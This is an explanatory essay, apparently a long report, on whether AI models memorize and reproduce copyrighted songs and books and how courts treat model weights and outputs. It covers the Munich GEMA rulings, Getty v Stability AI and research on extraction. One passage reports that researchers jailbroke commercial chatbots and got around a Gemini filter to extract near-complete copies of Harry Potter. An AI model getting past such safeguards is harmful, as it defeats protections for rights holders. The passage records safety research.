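An algorithm would at least apply the same standard to every song. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) used 20 American cases to test whether measures of melodic similarity could predict court rulings. Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) list edit distance among the methods for that sample. Edit distance is the number of notes one must insert, delete or change to turn one melody into another. It solves the problem of the extra C in the invented example, because deleting that note restores the match.

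Yuan and colleagues compared algorithms with human listeners on 17 decided cases in *Perceptual Vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (2020). Participants agreed with the courts in 50% to 60% of the cases, and their agreement did not differ significantly according to which of three versions of the songs they were given. An algorithm that compared melodies and another that compared audio each matched 12 of the 17 rulings, or 71%. This is weak evidence of skill, because coin tosses would match at least 12 rulings about 7% of the time.

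The group expanded the sample to 40 cases in 2023. Participants received the full audio, the melody alone or the lyrics alone. People who heard the full audio did best, matching up to 83% of rulings, while the most accurate algorithm matched 75%. People who had only the lyrics did no better than chance. The researchers had expected the melody to give the best results, because courts have traditionally treated it as the key to infringement.

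One possible reason is that judges and juries also respond to the sound of a record, even when the law requires them to focus on the composition. Another, suggested in *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* on the musicology blog Musicologize, is that a melody is harder to interpret without its harmony.

Musicologize also points to a more serious limitation, which is that the 40 cases did not include disputes that focused on sampling or on whether the shared material was protected. The researchers therefore left out cases in which two songs are plainly similar but both resemble older music. Matching 75% of the remaining rulings is weak evidence that software could have decided *Gray v. Hudson*, where the outcome depended on filtering. Agreement with courts is also a doubtful measure of success when rulings are as contested as the one on "Blurred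 Lines".

Researchers now use similar tools on generated music. *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 paper by Roh and colleagues that the Munich court cites, combines human evaluation with automatic scores for features such as melody, rhythm, harmony and style. Exact matching would miss most copies, because audio models discard fine detail during training and rarely return a recording unchanged. Looser scores catch more copies but can also flag songs that share only a genre, so a high style score is a reason to examine an output but does not show that it infringes.

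### When the copier is a model

A human composer usually releases one version of a song, and the court compares that version with the earlier work. A model can produce hundreds of outputs, and the claimant can choose the one closest to the earlier work. For each song, GEMA entered the same prompt between 4 and 176 times, making 338 entries in all. Suno's service makes two recordings for each prompt, so GEMA would have had about 676 to choose from. It submitted six, one for each song, and said it had picked the ones that showed the infringement most clearly.

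Of Frank's two questions from *Arnstein*, this selection affects only whether the model copied at all. It can weaken the inference of copying because more attempts make a coincidental match more likely. If an unrelated output has a 1% chance of resembling a given song by coincidence, the chance of at least one such match is about 4% after 4 attempts and about 83% after 176. The selection doesn't affect whether a particular recording takes too much, since a recording that reproduces a protected melody does so regardless of how many others don't.

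Coincidence was not a serious explanation for the matches in *GEMA v Suno*, because Suno did not dispute that the six songs were in its training data, and the matches extended over whole verses and refrains, where the chance of an accidental match is far below 1%. The court therefore thought it did not matter to the question of copying that GEMA had submitted only one output per song. The court rejected GEMA's separate claim that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song whenever he chooses. GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing versions, but it did not submit them after Suno disputed this.

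Picking one output from many would be a bigger problem if the similarity were as slight as it was in *Gray v. Hudson*. Short stock patterns are the most likely to recur by chance, so someone who generates enough songs will eventually find a few familiar notes in one of them. A claimant who relies on a short match should therefore keep every output and disclose how many there were, so that the court can judge whether the match was more than coincidence.

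## How often do models reproduce protected works, and what prompts does it take?

A model may be able to reproduce almost all of one book and almost none of another, and the prompt makes a large difference too. GEMA entered the lyrics of well-known songs into Suno up to 176 times each, whereas Shane asked Claude once for a love song. GEMA's results are therefore a poor basis for estimating Shane's risk.

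### Why models memorize

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that came next in the training text more likely. The model learns only general patterns of grammar, fact and style from most passages, but for a few, the probabilities of the original tokens rise so high that it can continue the passage word for word.

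Repetition in the training data is one of the strongest causes of reproduction. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found models regenerate duplicated passages much more often than unique ones. This affects famous works most, because people quote them all over the web. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose parameters anyone can download. The largest ones, from several companies, had memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines that appear on many websites. A developer that deleted duplicate copies of the novel from its training data would still have those quotations in it.

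Distinctive wording probably also makes a model more likely to reproduce a text, because an unusual phrase, unlike a stock one, has usually been followed by the same words every time it appeared in the training data. Similarly, image models reliably reproduce characters with distinctive visual features across many different prompts, according to earlier research reported in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026).

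Larger models generally memorize more, but models of similar size can differ widely. By one measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, could reproduce about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* in short pieces. Two Chinese models of similar size, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, could reproduce about 4% and 6%. Training data may explain part of the gap, since neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has disclosed whether it used the whole book. But newer Llama models tend to memorize more of a given book than older ones of similar size, even though Meta trained all of them on the same collection of books.

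A deployer can make a model more likely to reproduce protected works by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama models reproduced almost none of a set of public-domain texts before being fine-tuned on them, but reproduced nearly exact passages afterward.

### How probabilities turn into copies

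The chance that a model reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the chances of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens has a 90% chance, the passage has a chance of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues gave several models the start of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* about "careless people". One early Llama model completed it exactly 35% of the time, which requires an average chance of about 98% per token. Microsoft's Phi 4 would have needed more than 62 tries on average to complete it exactly once.

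Whether a model reproduces a passage also depends on how the software picks each token. If it always takes the most likely one, the same prompt gives the same output every time. Many services instead choose at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the output varies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) found that tests that always take the most likely token miss some memorized text. In one example, the correct token was the second most likely at one point, so the output left the original and never returned to it. Random sampling reproduced the same passage 16.2% of the time.

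Hayes and colleagues therefore measure extraction over a given number of tries. If one sample reproduces a passage with probability q, then n samples all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.01, the chance is 63% over 100 tries and 83% over 176, as with the coincidental matches in the Suno example. A 95% chance would take 299 tries. The formula assumes that samples are independent and that the prompt and settings stay the same.

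The same arithmetic applies when many users each try a prompt once. If the prompt returns a protected passage once in 10,000 tries and a million people enter it, the deployer should expect to produce about 100 copies, even though each user is very unlikely to receive one.

### How long a match has to be

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's usual minimum for a match to count as evidence of memorization. A shorter match may be a common phrase, or the prompt may have supplied the words. For example, a chatbot that is given the first sentence of a *Harry Potter* book and told to repeat it can do so without having memorized it.

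To check their method, Cooper and colleagues ran it on a 2025 novel, which the model could not have memorized because it came out after training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being generated. They counted a passage as extractable only if its chance was at least one in a thousand, so their figures probably include few coincidental matches.

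### Generic requests

In an early study, *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues measured how much text models copy when given ordinary prompts. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 prompts, such as a request for a travel blog post about Rwanda, and searched ten terabytes of web text for matches. Between 7% and 15% of a typical model's output was in strings of at least 50 characters (about ten words) that also appeared online. Rates were similar in logs of real conversations with older models.

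These figures don't measure infringement, or even memorization in the strict sense, because ten words is far below the usual minimum and many of the strings were stock phrases. Two comparisons still suggest that memorization played a part. Stories and explanations written by people overlapped with the web less than those the models wrote from the same prompts. The models' news articles also overlapped almost twice as much when they covered events before the models' training ended as when they covered later events.

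Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. The longest match came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Asking for more creativity lowered the average overlap but did not prevent occasional very long matches.

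This is mostly reassuring for someone like Shane, who wants a love song. But the search counted only exact matches, so it would have missed lyrics that merely resemble a protected song.

Aerni and colleagues had to use web text as a stand-in for training data because the companies do not publish theirs. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* by testing three models whose training data is public. They prompted the models with everyday sentences and with sentences from sources similar to the training data, and compared the results with those of the standard extraction test, in which the prompt is the first 50 tokens of a training document. They removed any sentence that appeared in the training data, which for one model meant discarding 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences.

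The extraction test recovered 4 to 57 times as much near-exact text as prompting with ordinary sentences did. In the extraction test, 14 to 52 in 10,000 responses were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with at most 3 in 10,000 responses to ordinary sentences.

Surprisingly, the models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt, or just one common word, as they did in the extraction test, and sometimes more. Most of it was software licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Few authors would sue over text like that, so a model can reproduce a lot of text and still carry a low risk of infringement. The results apply only loosely to commercial chatbots, because the three models had not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, and two had learned from openly licensed text.

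### Requests that name a work or supply part of it

Evidence on prompts that merely name a work comes more from litigation than from measurement. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites *GEMA v OpenAI*, a 2025 Munich case about song lyrics, as an example of copying with simple prompts. The case concerned particular songs, so it does not show how often such prompts reproduce a work.

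Researchers know much more about prompts that supply part of a work. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half the books at random and half deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book in small steps, giving each model 50 tokens at a time and calculating the chance that it would produce exactly the next 50.

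The table shows the share of each of two books that falls within passages a model had at least the stated chance of reproducing on each try. Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, wrote *Sandman Slim*.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
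| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books looked more like *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. An average across thousands of books is poor evidence about any one of them. The authors suing Meta also differed widely in how much of their work the model had memorized, since it had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

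Longer prompts extracted more text. With 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of *Beloved*, and with 800 tokens it could reproduce nearly 80%. Other passages could not be extracted, however much text the researchers supplied.

This method detects memorization well, but it would be an impractical way to read a book. The reader would already need half of the text, and might need a thousand tries to get some of the pieces, without knowing which one was right. *Harry Potter* was an exception. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, starting from the book's opening words. They had full control of the model, which someone using a company's chatbot does not have.

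### Commercial models and their safeguards

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the rest, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. For two of the models, they first had to defeat the safeguards with a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed for that purpose. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

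| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Jailbreak needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

Claude returned nearly all of four books, two of which were still in copyright in the United States. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, although a more persistent approach recovered more text. The percentages can understate the copying, since 4% of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words.

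The researchers mostly reported their most successful run, used different settings for each model, and chose books they expected the models to have memorized. The table therefore can't show which company's model is safest. It also isn't always clear whether a safeguard failed or was absent. Gemini needed no jailbreak, but in early runs a filter against reciting copyrighted material stopped it from returning text, and the researchers then found a way around the filter. Their later requests to Gemini both supplied part of the work and got past a safeguard, so they don't fit neatly into one of the four kinds of prompt.

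A more dramatic claim appears in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper whose authors fine-tuned three commercial models and reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper argues that the measurement behind this figure is invalid:

- It counted matches of only five words, and pooled them from 100 attempts at each excerpt.
- The prompts contained detailed summaries of the text that the models were supposed to recall, so a model could have rebuilt some phrases from the summary.
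- The authors did not test books that the models could not have seen. In a control experiment that they described as showing almost no extraction, the same measure still came to 19.4% for one book.

The criticism of the headline figure is persuasive, but it does not show that fine-tuning is harmless. The paper also reports unbroken passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as genuine, and Cooper thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text. The dispute matters outside the field because people preparing lawsuits had asked Cooper about using the paper as evidence.

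In the note, Cooper also distinguishes extraction from market substitution, in which a copy is good enough to replace a purchase. Cooper estimates that generating fragments of all 81 books in the study cost at least $11,500 for one of the three models, or about $140 a book, and a reader would have needed the original book to put the fragments in order. Ahmed and colleagues came closer to substitution. They extracted most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini for about $2.44, though the nearly complete copy from Claude cost about $120, far more than a paperback.

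### Images and music

Haviv and colleagues describe how researchers have used carefully designed prompts to get image models to produce near-duplicates of particular photographs, with the same pose, lighting and framing. They also describe image models drawing recognizable copyrighted characters in response to generic requests, in poses and scenes that match no training picture. Users are more likely to generate these characters by accident than near-duplicate photographs, and a search for duplicate images would not detect them.

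There is less evidence on music. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) reports that Suno told an American court its training data includes "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. A well-known song was therefore likely in the training set, but that doesn't make it likely that the model memorized it. GEMA's six infringing recordings don't establish a reproduction rate either, because GEMA did not submit the other 670 or so.

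### What a model can do and what it usually does

When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, OpenAI called GPT-4's reproduction of long passages from the newspaper "fringe behavior", according to Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter*. The newspaper's examples and OpenAI's description could both be accurate, because a worst case shows only that a model can reproduce a work. The harm authors should expect depends on how many people use the model, how often their requests return protected text, and how much each copy costs the author.

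Barmina and colleagues distinguish a model's capability to copy, measured by an extraction test, from its propensity to copy in ordinary use. Their score divides the rate of copying in ordinary use by the sum of the two rates, so a score of 0.5 means the rates are equal. If the extraction test recovers between 4 and 57 times as much text as ordinary use does, the score lies between about 0.02 and 0.2. Because the score is a ratio, a model that copies a lot under both conditions can score the same as one that rarely copies at all.

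Researchers have studied whether models can reproduce protected works much more than how often they do so in ordinary use. Trying to extract a book requires only access to the model and a book suspected of being in its training data. A good estimate of ordinary copying requires realistic requests and the training data to compare the answers with. Deployers have records of real requests, and developers have the training data, but outsiders usually have neither. The two main studies of ordinary prompts also counted all matching text, whether or not copyright protected it, so they don't show how often an ordinary user receives an infringing output.

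The commercial models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released more capable ones. Current chatbots could reproduce protected works more often, because larger models tend to memorize more, or less often, if they have better filters and cleaner training data.

Liability could depend on whether a model reproduces protected work in ordinary use or only when someone tries to extract it. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces a copy than when it takes hundreds or thousands of prompts. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to consider how easily a work can be extracted when deciding whether the model itself contains a copy.

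### Why memorization is not the same as legal copying

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Models memorize phone numbers, software licenses and stock images of a blank T-shirt on a mannequin, and copyright protects little or none of this. An image of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident may infringe even if the model memorized no such picture. Language models can likewise continue a novel with the same characters and relationships without using any of its sentences.

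How much a match matters also depends on the kind of work. Copyright in a factual news report covers little more than its wording, so little besides a long verbatim match would infringe. A novel with well-developed characters has broader protection, so a test for identical strings alone can miss a copy that a court would recognize.

Haviv and colleagues also object that extraction tests rely on what the tester already knows. In the English case *Getty Images v Stability AI*, for example, Getty got an image model to reproduce Getty's watermark with prompts that imitated the exact form of Getty's own captions. For generated outputs, Haviv and colleagues want researchers to report whether the similarity is to protected expression, whether it persists across different prompts, and whether the model would have produced a similar output if it had never had access to the work.

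Those requirements are sensible and would rule out much of what the overlap studies count. The objection about prior knowledge is strongest when a prompt contains half of the passage or a close description of a picture. It is much weaker for *Harry Potter*, because the opening words of a novel cannot supply the next 300 pages, so that text must have come from the model's parameters.

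## Is a model that can reproduce a work itself a copy of it?

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model that produced a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The download is essentially a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. If that file counts as a copy of the novel, Meta made the copy during training, before any user typed a prompt, and everyone who hosts or passes on the file makes another. If it doesn't, the finished model makes no copy until a prompt leads it to output the text.

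A copy can still be lawful, for instance under fair use. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that weights can be copies but take no position on which of those copies infringe.

In *Andersen v. Stability AI* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, American courts rejected the plaintiffs' broader claim that a model is a derivative work of its training material simply because the model learned from that material. According to Lemley and Cooper, no US court has ruled on the narrower claim, which covers only the works that a model memorized.

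### Copies that people cannot read

In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that piano rolls were not copies of songs, because nobody could read the music from the holes in the paper. Congress later rejected that approach. The current Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that holds a work in stable form and lets people perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device".

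An MP3 file fits this definition. It consists of numbers that a listener can't interpret, and the software that makes it discards detail the ear would hardly notice, but any music player can turn it back into the song. It therefore isn't enough for a developer to argue that weights are only numbers, or that training discards detail. Suno made both arguments in Munich. The second would have been more useful against a record company, because GEMA claimed rights only in the compositions, and a melody can remain recognizable after a loss of detail that would ruin a recording.

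Weights also differ from an MP3 file in how a work is retrieved. A music player returns the same song every time without needing any information about it, whereas a model needs a prompt and may return something else. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Cooper and Grimmelmann quote, mocked the *New York Times* lawsuit on this ground, writing that a toothpick also contains the newspaper's lead article if you measure it precisely enough and translate the measurement into English.

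The joke works because the instructions for measuring the toothpick would have to contain the whole article. A model's probabilities give a rough way to check whether the same is true of a prompt. If a model continues a prompt with a particular passage with probability p, someone who wanted to specify that passage would have to add

log₂(1/p) bits

of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The early Llama model that completed the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* 35% of the time needed about 1.5 bits. For passages from the novel that came out after training, with chances below one in a quadrillion, the figure is about 50 bits or more. The toothpick needs the full text. This calculation leaves out whatever the prompt itself gives away.

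### Does the model hold the work, or only the means to make it?

OpenAI's defenders tend to describe a model as a neutral tool, like a video recorder, that some people misuse. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that training makes a model better at producing some outputs than others. A new video recorder has no film in it, whereas a model's developer has already chosen the data and the training process, which affect what the model memorizes.

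Haviv and colleagues accept that weights contain information about the training data but deny that this makes the weights a copy of that data. In their view, courts have cared less about whether information is present than whether people can retrieve it. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody has contains as much information as the original file, but it is arguably not a copy. They also point out that scientists can reconstruct pictures from scans of a viewer's brain, although nobody would say the brain contains a copy of the picture.

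The encrypted file is a good example, but it helps developers only when a work is hard to extract from the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Llama 3.1 without a decryption key. The comparison with the brain is weaker. George Harrison's memory of "He's So Fine" did not infringe copyright until he used it in a song, but nobody could have copied that memory and sent it to a million people, as they can with a file of model weights.

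Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's part: who starts the process, how specific the prompt is and how much of the work it contains. They cite *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004), in which a US appeals court said that merely owning a machine that others use to make illegal copies does not make someone a direct infringer. That ruling is relevant to who made an output, but it doesn't settle whether the model already contained a copy. A shop that lets customers photocopy novels would be in a different position if the photocopier had arrived with a novel in its memory.

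Some scholars, including Oren Bracha, object to treating storage as a physical question. They argue that copyright protects expression, and nobody reads or enjoys a model's parameters. This seems stronger as an argument for changing the law than as an account of how the law now defines a copy. Courts generally treat digitizing a book as copying even if no one reads the scan, and then ask whether fair use excuses it.

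Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented defendants in AI copyright cases, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, but had no clients as of July 2026. Under this approach, on the evidence from Llama 3.1 70B, the model file would be a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. *Beloved* is harder to classify because the model could reproduce most of it only from long prompts.

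GEMA's tests show how much depends on the meaning of "straightforward". Its 4 prompts for "Mambo No. 5" would have made 8 recordings, fewer than the 10 a day that Suno gives away. Its 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would have made 352, which is more than a month of free use but within the 500 included in a $10 monthly subscription. A court could reasonably find that making even 352 recordings is easy for a determined user but hard for an ordinary one.

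The functional approach fits the statute's wording fairly well, since a copy is something from which people *can* perceive the work. But it has the awkward result that an unchanged file could become a copy because somebody published a better way to prompt it. Courts would also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the service around it, since a filter can make extraction much harder. Lemley and Cooper themselves find the outcome unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law.

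### The Munich rulings on storage

In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), the Munich court became the first to find that a language model contained copies of protected works. It held that memorizing song lyrics in the model was a reproduction under German law, separate from the copies in the training data, and that the exception for text and data mining did not apply.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes the judges for giving decisive weight to prompts that looked simple and for accepting a selection of screenshots as proof that the songs were stored in the model. Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation for a long lyric, but selected screenshots can't show how easily the model produced the lyrics, which a court applying a functional test would need to know.

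OpenAI also relied on an exception for including a work incidentally in other material. The court said that the other material must itself be a work, and that a model is not one. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, objects that the English, French and German versions of the EU directive all refer to "other material", not to another work. The post is probably right about the wording, but it is less clear that a famous lyric is incidental to a model that returns it on request.

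*GEMA v Suno* (July 2026) extended the reasoning to music. In a separate item of its order, Munich Regional Court I forbade Suno to reproduce the six songs in Germany by storing parameters in versions 3.5 and 4 of its model. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. Suno trained the model in the United States but served German users from copies on servers in Germany. It later denied this, but the judges disregarded the denial because it came too late, as Conventus Law reports.

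Suno argued that its parameters had too little room for even 1% of the training data, and that nobody could explain why these six songs should be among the few that fit. The first point may well be true, but it proves little, because Llama 3.1 70B memorized very little of most books but nearly all of *1984*. The likely explanation for the six songs is that GEMA chose hits, and models memorize what appears most often in their training data.

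The judges inferred storage from the outputs. According to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), they also accepted "indirect perceptibility" as enough for a reproduction, meaning that a person need only be able to perceive the song through the music generator. It did not matter that the model held the song as probable sequences of tokens. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form". The result is close to the American rule about perceiving a work with the aid of a machine.

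The court's idea of memorization is looser than the one researchers use. Cooper and Grimmelmann require a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a work, while the judges asked whether listeners would recognize the song. The two tests would give the same result for the verse of "Forever Young", where a single note differs, but might not for the refrain of "Rasputin", where much of the melody is at other pitches. If a recognizable output always proved that the model had stored the work, a model that had learned to draw Darth Vader in new scenes would contain a copy of Darth Vader, and there would be no distinction between memorizing and generalizing.

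### Getty Images v Stability AI

The High Court in London reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (November 2025). Getty had dropped its claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it could not show that any of the training took place in the UK. Its remaining claim was for secondary infringement, which in English law includes importing or dealing in an "article" that the defendant knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy.

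The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, so a downloaded model could be one. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion did not store Getty's photographs. According to Simmons & Simmons, the court found no memorization in that particular model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear an appeal on November 10, 2026.

The English and German rulings reached different outcomes mostly because the courts found different facts. The Munich judges found that the models had memorized the works in dispute, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion had not. Her finding does not mean that image models never memorize, because researchers had already got a version of Stable Diffusion to reproduce the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz.

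The claims also rested on different rights. GEMA could rely on the basic right of reproduction because it alleged copying in Germany, while Getty had to show that something made abroad and brought into the UK was an infringing copy. English law counts electronic storage as copying, so an English court could still hold that a model shown to have memorized a song is a copy of it. If the two courts disagree, it is about how to describe weights. Smith treated them as the product of learned patterns, while the Munich judges thought that a pattern precise enough to reproduce a song was the song in another form.

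### The advice to the EU's highest court

*Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a Hungarian publisher's complaint about Google's chatbot Gemini. In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

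*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) nevertheless discusses training, and considers the trained model itself when analysing acts of reproduction. Szpunar warns that his views on these hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional, so the opinion is a weak basis for predicting how the Court would treat weights, even if the judges follow his advice on the rest of the case.

He is clearer that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. The exception requires lawful access, however, and *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he would not accept access gained by getting around technical protection. Suno would fail that condition because it copied the songs from YouTube by bypassing a measure that prevents downloads.

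Keeping a model could be unlawful even if the developer trained it lawfully. The exception allows developers to keep copies only for as long as mining requires, and the Munich court reasoned that a song stored in a model serves no further analysis. The Court of Justice would still have to agree on both points.

### What happens when a developer releases the weights

Suno kept its model under its own control, so a single order against the company could cover it. An open-weight release puts the same file on many computers, and who has infringed before anyone prompts the model then depends on whether that file counts as a copy of the work.

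| View of the weights | Uploading or hosting the file | Downloading it to run a service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper and Grimmelmann | Copies every memorized work | Copies every memorized work |
| Lemley and Cooper | Copies only the works that are straightforward to extract | Copies only those works |
| Haviv and colleagues | Extraction alone does not prove that it copies any work | The same |

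TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* describes an even broader argument, that any release of a model infringes the rights of everyone whose work went into it. Neither the research nor the Munich rulings support this argument, because a model memorizes most of its training data poorly or not at all.

If a small German company downloaded Llama 3.1 to run a customer-service chatbot, it would have had no say in the training data, and the chatbot might never produce a line of *Harry Potter*. Under the reasoning in *GEMA v Suno*, the company would still reproduce the novel by putting the weights on its server, unless an exception applied. No court has gone this far, and the defendant in the Munich case had trained the model itself. But the right of reproduction does not depend on who did the training. In England, the same company would have a better defense to a claim of secondary infringement,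 at least until someone told it what the model contained.

Filters would not help much. A deployer can block outputs that match a protected work, but GEMA argued that Suno's safeguards addressed only regurgitation and left the memorized songs in the model. Anyone who downloads open weights can also remove the filter. A company that has not published its weights could move them out of Germany, although Suno would remain liable for offering the service there. A developer that has published its weights cannot control where they go or recall them.

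Because US statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, more downloads would not increase the statutory damages Meta owed, though each independent host could owe a separate award. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, and no one can simply remove one novel from a model's weights. An order over a few books could therefore require a developer to destroy the whole model, including the parts that infringe no one's rights.

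*Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, by a group of copyright scholars, warns that a rash decision in the Google case could push Europe towards AI that non-European multinationals offer only as a service. A broad rule on storage would push it further in that direction. Large companies can afford licenses and keep their weights on servers of their choice, while a university or small firm that wants to publish a model would have to show that the model had memorized nothing that mattered. That would be hard, because an extraction test can prove that a model memorized a work, but a test that extracts nothing may only mean that the tester did not find the right prompt.

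## Who makes the copy, the user who prompts or the company that runs the model?

An output that reproduces protected work is a new copy, whether or not the model's weights also count as one. When Shane asked for a love song, he typed the prompt and Anthropic's computers generated the lyrics. If Anthropic made the copy on his screen, the song's copyright owner can sue it for direct infringement. If Shane made it, the owner can hold Anthropic only secondarily liable, and the Supreme Court narrowed secondary liability in March 2026.

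American courts decide whether the user or the company made the copy by asking whose volitional conduct caused it. They developed this test for internet servers and video recorders, and it is hard to apply to an AI model that can reproduce a work its user neither supplied nor asked for.

### Servers, copiers and recorders

The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, posted writings by the church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an online discussion group. His messages went through a small bulletin board and then Netcom, a large internet access provider. Netcom's computers automatically copied the messages, stored them for 11 days and passed them on. Direct infringement requires no intent, so the copyright owners argued that Netcom had infringed simply because its machines made copies.

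Judge Ronald Whyte disagreed. He held that there must still be "some element of volition or causation", and that this is missing when someone else merely uses a company's system to make a copy. He compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. Under the owners' theory, every server that relayed Erlich's messages would have infringed too.

The volition requirement is mostly about causation, although the word "volition" suggests a state of mind. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit looked for evidence that Zillow had selected the material, instigated the copying, or exercised control beyond the general operation of its website.

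*Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008) concerned a video recorder that the cable company Cablevision planned to run for its customers. A customer would choose a program with a remote control, and Cablevision would store the recording on its own hard drives. The Second Circuit held that the customer made the copy, just as the owner of a home video recorder does, because the customer "actually presses the button". The court distinguished this from a copy shop whose employees make copies to order, because an employee decides to carry out each request, whereas Cablevision's system would run automatically on the customer's command.

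The court acknowledged that Cablevision had more influence over what its customers copied than a copy shop does, since it chose which channels to carry. But this did not make Cablevision the one making the copies, because it did not choose the programs on those channels. The court contrasted this with video on demand, where the company selects each program in advance.

Justice Antonin Scalia made the choice of content the main test for direct infringement in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He reasoned that a copy shop is not a direct infringer because its customers choose what to copy. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but it can infringe directly because it chooses the films in its catalog. The majority did not adopt Scalia's test and held Aereo directly liable for performing television programs over the internet, mainly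 because its service closely resembled cable television.

| Machine | Who supplies the work | Who picks it | Who starts the copying | Maker of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public photocopier | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Netcom's servers | Person posting | Person posting | Person posting | Person posting |
| Cablevision's recorder | Cablevision, from the channels it carried | Customer | Customer | Customer |
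| Video on demand | Company | Company picks the catalog, customer picks the title | Customer | Company, on Scalia's view |
| Model given a generic request | Developer, through the training data | Nobody | User | Unsettled |

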